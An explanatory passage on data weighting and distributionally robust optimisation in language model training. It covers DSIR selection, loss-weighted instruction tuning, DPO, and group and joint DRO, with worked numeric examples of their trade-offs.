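In the paper's test, a small BERT-style model trained on text that DSIR selected from the Pile averaged over 2 points higher on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, than one trained on randomly selected text. It had a similar lead over a model trained on text chosen by an older method. According to *DsDm* (2024), that method scores documents with a classifier and was originally developed to choose data for GPT-3. The results support resampling towards a known target, but a test on one small model is weak evidence about much larger ones.

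### Fine-tuning and preference training

Fine-tuning is sometimes too short for the effect of weighting to fade. Liang and colleagues tested weights based on each example's current loss in instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to follow requests. Their main runs processed about 12,800 of 100,000 examples, so ordinary training did not complete one pass through the data. Weighting raised MMLU accuracy from 39.4 to 42.9 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 31.9 to 45.3 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model. The second gain may be large mainly because the baseline was not far above guessing. On a 14-billion-parameter model, weighting scored 2.7 points higher than training on randomly selected examples.

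Preference training uses pairs of answers that people have compared. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]$$

where π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the model gives an answer now and before preference training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The value σ(m) acts as the model's probability for the recorded preference.

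*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the group DRO objective to this loss. The mix of groups, such as annotators from different countries, may shift while each group's preferences stay fixed.

Suppose 80 per cent of annotators always prefer a short answer to a given prompt and 20 per cent always prefer a long one. Ordinary DPO gives the short answer a preference probability of 0.8, so the losses are 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Group DRO gives it a probability of 0.5, so both losses are 0.69. The worst loss falls by more than half, but the model now ranks neither answer above the other, which suits neither group well. If the prompt showed which group the user belonged to, the model could satisfy both groups, and the two objectives would no longer conflict.

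The alternative is joint DRO, in which the whole distribution of prompts, answers and preferences may shift within some f-divergence of the data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) belongs to this line of work. For a Kullback-Leibler radius ρ, the general dual formula turns the DPO objective into

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\gamma>0}\;\Big\{\gamma\rho+\gamma\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell/\gamma}\big]\Big\}$$

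At γ = 1, each comparison's weight is proportional to 1/σ(m), so a comparison that the model gives a probability of 0.1 counts nine times as much as one it gives 0.9.

Like other forms of joint DRO, this objective is sensitive to label noise. If 10 per cent of comparisons are recorded in reverse and the model always gives the true preference a probability of 0.9, the reversed comparisons have half of the total weight when γ = 1. Training lowers the model's probability for the true preference to 0.75, whereas ordinary DPO would leave it at 0.9. The lower confidence is useful if people in the target population disagree more often than the annotators did, but it makes the model worse if the reversed comparisons are just mistakes.

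Robust optimisation can run into similar problems in other kinds of training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. The extra weight could go to problems the model is close to solving, but it could also be wasted on problems the model cannot solve at all. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains one model to imitate several others. Because its training signals are noisy, it combines DRO with statistical methods that limit the influence of outliers.
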